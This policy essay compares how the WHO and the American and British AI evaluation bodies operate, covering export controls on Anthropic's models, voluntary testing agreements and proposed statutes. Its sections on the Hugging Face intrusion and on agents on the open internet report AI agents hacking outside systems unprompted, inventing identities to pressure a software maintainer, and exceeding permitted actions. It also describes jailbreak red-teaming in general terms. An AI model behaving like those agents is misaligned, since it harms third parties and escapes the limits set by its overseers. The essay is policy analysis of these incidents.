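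In his theory, the outcome depends on whether supporters can persuade others that the powers were proportionate. This is easier if the danger still seems great and the measures seem to have worked, and harder if the measures intruded on widely accepted rights. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the UN Security Council began to make general laws for all states and to impose sanctions on suspected terrorists, who had no way to appeal. The lawmaking became normal practice, but the sanctions met years of resistance, including from the EU's Court of Justice, and the Council eventually added safeguards.

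Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the WHO's authority ratcheted up after SARS, because the 2005 Regulations made many of its improvised powers legal. Benvenisti (2020) argues instead that governments passed up the chance in 2005 to give the WHO the tools it had used so well against SARS, which left it unable to secure cooperation in a pandemic. Both are partly right, because the Regulations let the WHO act on unofficial reports and declare an emergency against a state's wishes, but also tied these powers to consultations and kept its advice non-binding.

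Kreuder-Sonnen's example of a rollback is the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Some European governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic, so its declaration committed them to large purchases even though it had no legal force. The disease turned out milder than many had feared. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating, and pointed out that it had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret and that some of its advisers had ties to drug companies. The WHO later published the names of members of such committees and loosened the link between its pandemic phases and what countries should do. In 2014, it declared the Ebola emergency months after the first warnings. The backlash over swine flu may have made it more cautious, but it may also have feared upsetting the affected governments.

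The WHO gained less authority from Covid-19 than from SARS, although Covid-19 killed thousands of times as many people. Covid-19 is not a clear test of the theory, however, because in 2020 the WHO mostly kept to its rules, so there were few improvised powers for governments to keep or remove. Its supporters had to ask for new powers without being able to show that they had already worked. The danger had also receded by the time the negotiations ended in 2024, which on Kreuder-Sonnen's account weakens the case for stronger authority.

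## The United States: a voluntary evaluator and the use of export controls

The International Health Regulations oblige governments to report dangerous outbreaks, but no federal law obliges an American AI developer to show its models to the Commerce Department's evaluation centre. Yet in June 2026 the department used an export law to force Anthropic, a leading developer, to take its two newest models offline within hours. The centre seems to have had little influence on the decision.

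### An evaluator with three names

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but he kept the institute. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the new name reflected a focus on innovation and standards, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had promised in May that "we're not going to regulate it", as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported.

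The centre has its present name because Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). According to its web page (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*), it writes guidelines, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also assesses foreign models and is supposed to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

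The centre gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The original agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not require anyone to publish test results.

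In May 2026 the centre reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they provide for tests before release, further tests afterwards, and joint research. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified facilities. Developers may improve their products in response to the findings but don't have to.

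The centre cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone, and it has very little money. Its budget of $10 million has not grown since 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund raised the 2026 total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Despite its small budget, the centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer, a news site whose main funder also supports work on AI safety.

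### Whether voluntariness brought the companies in

All five large developers agreed to be tested by an evaluator that could not punish them, as the claim predicts. But they may have had other reasons, such as free testing by experts and good relations with a government that buys their products. Not all of them wanted the evaluator to stay weak. OpenAI asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a proper statute.

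Better evidence comes from the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* (The Next Web) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models and required a 90-day review before release. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony and said the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a voluntary version twelve days after the cancelled ceremony.

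The stronger draft made the review compulsory, and the president signed only after officials had removed that requirement. The developers' influence was political, since they and their allies could persuade the president. A compulsory review would not have needed the developers' consent, so the episode does not show that any of them would have stayed away from a stronger evaluator. Such a review might also have failed in court without an act of Congress.

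### Executive Order 14409

The centre was already losing influence when Trump signed the order. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. In May White House officials made the centre take down its announcement of the three new agreements while they finished the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

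Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the main technical decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency.

1. The developer may ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this with a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
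3. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order says that nothing in this procedure authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for an AI model. The officials responsible must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director, but the order does not mention the centre. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if large developers decline to take part, if the government defines "covered" too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities, so the ability to help make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

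The following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of model testing. Some publication continued, since the centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But the centre lost much of its ability to pressure American developers through publicity. Publicity is the main tool of a body without legal powers, and the Financial Action Task Force, for example, would achieve very little if it had to keep its lists secret.

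The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and discussed it at a meeting with several companies. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Other developers could not find out which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

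### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

| Date in June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
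| 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 14 | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
| 18 | Four members of Congress, two from each party, ask for the legal and technical basis |
| 23 | A customer sues the government |
| 26 | The department lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
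| 30 | The department withdraws the restrictions, and Fable 5 returns the next day |

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut out Americans as well.

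Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because it informs one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
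- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

### Whether using a model is an export

Congress and the Commerce Department wrote these rules mainly for goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach foreigners. When a customer sends Fable 5 a question over the internet, a computer in a data centre runs the model and sends back an answer, so the customer receives no part of the model.

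Between 2009 and 2014 the department issued three opinions stating that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the software or its underlying technology. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would let the department regulate remote access. Congress would have little need for the bill if the department already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is based on distillation. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access may eventually give away some of the technology. But the regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code can count as an export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes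 reconstruct the code from it. The essay also describes as odd the idea that a rule about particular countries should justify restrictions on every foreign national.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department's concern some factual basis. The objection is that this law did not clearly cover that concern. The customer who sued, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the letter a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

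### Who decided, and what the centre's tests contributed

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including some from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though the experts who signed the open letter supported its position.

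Lutnick signed the order, but accounts differ on how he came to do so. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, as the Wall Street Journal had reported. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the centre was responsible for such assessments. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

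Transformer gives a less orderly account, in which Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders struggled for influence and Lutnick apparently mattered less. The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before the order, and Fall gave or received briefings on the model's abilities, but neither seems to have affected the outcome much.

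Kessler had good reason to present the decision as a technical one, and Transformer relied partly on unnamed sources. The centre could settle the matter by publishing what it found before 12 June. The four members of Congress asked for those findings in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and also asked whether other models had the same capability.

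More is known about the tests that came afterwards. According to Anthropic, the centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, it weakens Kessler's account, because the centre thought highly of the safeguards that had supposedly made the order necessary. The centre's tests probably contributed more to lifting the restrictions than to imposing them.

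### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for joint research.

In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls in return for three commitments from Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

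The government acted quickly despite the centre's lack of power. It issued the order three days after the models' release, whereas the British government took five months to nationalise Northern Rock. But the order was blunt. An evaluator with the right powers could have told Anthropic to fix one safeguard and left the models running. The department had only a law about foreigners, so it restricted foreigners' access, and customers everywhere lost both models.

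The episode also bears on the worry that companies will shut out evaluators if a government uses their findings to punish them. Anthropic offered more access after the order than before. But it was negotiating to get its main product back, so this is weak evidence of what a developer would do if it were free to refuse.

### GPT-5.6 and the threat behind a request

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, gave the government the partners' names, and called the arrangement a short-term step. The government later approved a wider release. According to Transformer, the centre was only marginally involved in either decision.

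Nobody ordered OpenAI to comply, but the request came two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models, and the company could easily guess what might follow a refusal. Kessler linked the shutdown to voluntary cooperation in July, when a member of Congress asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure.

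A threat of this kind makes the voluntary system stronger than its formal powers suggest. By Fearon's reasoning, the export order made going without an agreement worse for developers, so they should concede sooner. Whether they do largely depends on whether they think the threat is lawful, and a developer with good lawyers and plenty of money might test it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not told them to. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

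OpenAI handled most of the response itself. It identified its own agents as the likely source, contained them, and later paused part of its training for two weeks. It also let in outside investigators. Such investigations, like the centre's tests, depend on the developer's consent. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that AI companies can stop using independent evaluators or limit their access.

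The government responded mostly with questions and guidance. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said at a hearing that week that the incident showed how urgent the centre's work was, and a senator opened an inquiry in September. By mid-November the centre had issued practices, listed by NIST, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The executive order also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this is of limited use here because the main federal hacking law generally requires someone to have gained access intentionally.

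Export controls had suited the release of Fable 5, but they did not suit this problem, because the agents did the damage during a test inside the company, before there was any product to withdraw from foreigners. A review in the last 30 days before release would also have come too late. No federal agency had clear power to make a developer stop such a test or keep it stopped.

However, there is little sign that the administration wanted to use such a power. Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. OpenAI also paused some of its work without an order. The incident therefore shows that the power was missing, but not that the government tried to act and failed because it lacked that power.

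### The accord and the bills

The White House responded with a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether their systems behaved as intended. They also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems. The accord has no legal force, and the administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

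Members of Congress have proposed several alternatives. Most would strengthen evaluation without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

| Measure | Who would evaluate | Is it compulsory? | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | No | None |
| White House accord | Auditors working with the companies | No | None |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | The centre | No | None |
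| Great American AI Act (draft) | Licensed private auditors | Yes, for the largest developers | None, since developers could ignore the auditors' advice |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Yes, for covered models | Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release |

H.R. 9363 would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June, according to Mondaq. The bill would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, and might help it recruit. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expects the bill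 to let the centre do roughly what it does now, somewhat better.

The committee's unanimity fits the claim, because members of both parties quickly agreed on a bill that would compel no one. The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to have auditors. It would also suspend certain state laws on AI development for three years, which most Democrats opposed as drafted. The suspension was at least as much of an obstacle as the new duties for companies.

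The strongest proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or deploying it after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

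A law of this kind would have given Anthropic a known procedure instead of a letter on a Friday afternoon. It would help less in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, unless the detailed regulations treated a developer's internal tests as deployment. It would also make the NSA, rather than the civilian centre, the evaluator with power over releases. The NSA has more experience with secrets and cyberattacks, but outsiders would find it harder to judge whether its recommendations were sound.

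### The case for keeping evaluation voluntary

Supporters of voluntary evaluation can point out that developers have let the centre test unreleased models, often without safeguards, and might be less willing to help an inspector with legal powers. Sacks and other advisers warn that heavy testing could slow new products, whoever does it. Even a 30-day wait is long in an industry where developers release important models several times a year.

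The science of testing is also immature. Developers and governments have not agreed on how to judge the seriousness of a jailbreak, and Anthropic says that every safeguard in use has some weakness. It argued in June that blocking models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all new releases. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale that would score jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack they help, and how easy they are to use and discover. Until such measures exist, a regulator would have to rely heavily on its own judgment.

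Judging by the centre's recent history, a more serious risk is that politicians would misuse the power. The White House removed a director partly because of his former employer, stopped most of the centre's public work and then shut down that employer's models on disputed evidence. A licensing law would give such a government more ways to reward friends and punish enemies.

The government punished Anthropic without a licensing law, which weakens this argument. A statute could at least require evidence, set deadlines and allow appeals. Similar conditions persuaded the EU's Court of Justice to accept ESMA's power over short selling. Anthropic itself asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Without a law, developers may realistically face more secret letters. Voluntary access also protects the public least from the developer that most needs checking,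 because that developer can refuse.

### The position in December 2026

The centre has become less insulated since the summer. Fall resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

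The centre now sits below a Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

In the midterm elections on 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to help write AI bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Trahan is reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reports of safety incidents and leave stricter state laws in force, but her co-author, Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Leadership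 Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks.

H.R. 9363 and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill will lapse if they have not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but Trump can still veto them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so a compulsory review will need either the president's signature or a good number of Republican votes.

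## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the international network

The UK's AI Security Institute has no more legal power than its American counterpart, but it has several times the money and a closer relationship with its own government. It therefore gives a fairer idea of what an expert body can achieve without legal powers.

### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived that June to lead the government's new AI taskforce, the department responsible employed one AI researcher, according to a progress report by the AI Safety Institute (2024).

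In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. Several governments and leading developers also made a non-binding agreement there that governments should help test models before and after release. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, describes understanding the risks as a first step that would later inform regulation. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

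The founders therefore postponed legal powers rather than ruling them out. Sunak had said that he would not rush to regulate, and there seems to be no rejected draft of a stronger institute, so the institute's founding is weak evidence that leaving out powers eased agreement. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won a large majority in the 2024 election and could since have passed a law without those companies' consent.

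### Why the companies let it in

The institute hired people from the companies' laboratories, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, says this helped build trust. Government testers can also draw on secret information, unavailable to the companies, about weapons and cyberattacks. The companies get this help free, from a body that cannot punish them for what it finds. The institute's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

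Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have given the institute their main models before release, and Microsoft has also agreed to share its models. For some tests, the companies let the institute use the models without safeguards, as they do with the American centre, but they do not tell it how they trained them.

### What the tests achieved

The institute's best-known evaluation was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. The New York Times reports that the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

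One test used a simulated company network. To take it over, an attacker must complete 32 steps, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps per attempt. But the network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

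Other tests look for ways around a model's safeguards. The institute's red team, which plays the attacker, sends a model thousands of automated prompts in search of a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past its safety rules. The time needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The team still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

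The institute deserves some credit for the improvement. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen flaws that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed them all. But fixing a flaw costs a company far less than giving up a product, and no developer appears to have cancelled a release on the institute's advice.

OpenAI and Anthropic, in their documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credit the British institute with finding several flaws and the American centre with none. Transformer, which points this out, puts the institute's funding at almost six times the centre's and its staff at more than three times. Other reports imply a funding ratio of eight or more because they leave out the centre's temporary loan. The institute's annual budget of about £66 million (about $88 million) is 5.9 times the centre's funding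 with the loan and 8.8 times without it.

The institute also has better channels into government. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had come from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks. But none of these channels led to anyone who could hold back a model. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block them.

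### Agents on the open internet

In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the institute found that agents in its own tests had also acted against outsiders. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents could use the open internet, mainly to download tools, and the developers' filters against hacking were off.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took 19 unrequested actions against real people or organisations. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two, both in the same run, involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol included such actions.

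In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

These rates are a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the institute could not tell whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. These errors explain only part of the behaviour, because some agents went beyond what was permitted even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

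The institute noticed suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind. It published an account within ten days and planned an independent review with METR.

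It then looked for the same behaviour in simulation, again with OpenAI's filters off. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next leading model, carried out an attack of this kind in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute needed no legal powers to stop its own tests. It could not have made Anthropic change Mythos 5 or stopped another organisation from running similar tests, but there is no sign that it wanted to do either. The institute had also made much the same mistake as the companies. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. If a law let the institute demand the most dangerous models with their safeguards off, somebody would have to check its security too.

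### The argument over a statute

The argument over legal powers had begun before the incident. On 8 July Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a House of Commons committee that legislation might eventually have a place, but that the institute already received the leading companies' models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

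Five days later the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data policy, proposed a dedicated regulator with powers to compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harms appeared. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute called the AI Security Institute's technical capacity world-class but thought its findings were disconnected from regulatory action.

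Narayan's position changed little after the incident. According to ITPro's *Reports*, he said in August that he would look at compulsory testing if it would help, but that the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism".

His defence depended on access the institute could not guarantee. Reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The institute confirmed that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* calls this the first time a company had not submitted a major model to the institute before release.

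On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. He conceded that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill that would put the institute on a statutory footing and create a separate regulator with enforcement powers. The committee's proposals cover far more than frontier models. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) lists among them bans on certain uses, such as systems that manipulate people subliminally.

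Members of the House of Lords proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to create an emergency power to shut down AI systems or data centres that threaten critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The government rejected the proposal, saying the UK could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent misuse elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This reasoning applies to models running abroad, but it is a weak objection to shutting down a dangerous system in a British data centre.

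In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to amend the same cybersecurity bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the amendments would cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

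In November the Commons committee that had questioned Narayan in July went further than the human rights committee by calling for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and tests, and delay or forbid a release. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using the institute's evidence. Because the powers would cover training and testing, they could have applied to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, had it happened in Britain.

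As of December 2026, the institute still depends on voluntary agreements, and the government has not introduced an AI bill. A private member's bill to ban superintelligent systems was due for debate on 13 November, but such bills rarely become law. The institute's success may have contributed to the delay in legislating. Narayan cited its access when he defended voluntary testing, and the government told the human rights committee that the institute "complements the regulatory regimes we have", according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. The code for credit rating agencies similarly made a law look unnecessary. But ministers also want AI investment and good relations with Washington, and might have delayed a bill even without the institute.

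### Would legal powers cost the institute its access?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier AI but argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its reputation as a trusted, independent technical body. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to become a regulator.

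A separate regulator would not remove the worry entirely, since companies might tell the institute less if they feared the regulator would hear of it. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie responds to this objection by proposing strict limits on what the two bodies share. He also notes that companies already trust the institute not to pass confidential information to the competition and media regulators.

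Under this solution, the institute might find that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and be unable to tell the regulator, so the gap between finding a danger and preventing it would remain. Any workable rule would have to let the institute report its most serious findings to the regulator, even though companies would most want to keep those findings quiet.

The institute has never had legal powers, so there is no direct evidence of how they would affect its access. The indirect evidence mostly suggests that companies would keep working with it if it had them. OpenAI has asked for AI-specific rules in Britain with the institute at their centre, though a company may also ask for rules because it hopes to shape them. In the United States, Anthropic offered evaluators more access after the export order than before it, though it did so under pressure. With credit rating agencies,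 the American regulator got better information by using its legal powers than the European committee got by relying on goodwill.

Voluntary access also has weaknesses. Ritchie points out that if the institute tells a company about a new danger, the company may later find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim. Companies may therefore become less willing to share their models as the models become more dangerous.

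A British law would not have solved the problem in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not override the US government. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably keep the model out of Britain, and Mythos 5.1 was not available there anyway.

A statute could give the institute a right of access without the power to punish, though supporters and opponents often treat legal powers as a single package. British air accident investigators can demand wreckage, recordings and testimony by law, but they do not assign blame or impose penalties, and a separate authority regulates airlines. If the institute had a similar right, companies could not refuse testing, but they would have less to fear from it than from a regulator. They might still stop volunteering early versions and frank advice, which a law cannot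 easily compel. That risk is a good reason not to let the institute impose penalties, but a weak reason to deny it a right of access.

### An international network without obligations

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met that November in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

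The network's mission statement covers research, testing, common guidance and help for countries with less expertise. Neither founding document gives the network power over developers, requires members to share models or warn each other of dangers, or sets out a procedure for emergencies. Governments agreed on these terms quickly, but most of them had no domestic legal powers over AI models to pool.

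In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", as the British and American evaluators' names already did. It also describes a narrower purpose of agreeing on how to measure what a model can do, but not on how to respond to the results.

Common testing methods are useful because a company that faces ten different tests has ten times the work and can advertise the most flattering result. In a joint exercise in 2025, the network's members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. They did part of the testing in nine languages, and were more interested in learning how to run such tests than in the scores. In July 2026 members met in Seoul to continue work on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

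Two months later, the government of one founding member reportedly asked companies to withhold models from another member's evaluator. The founding documents did not forbid such a request.

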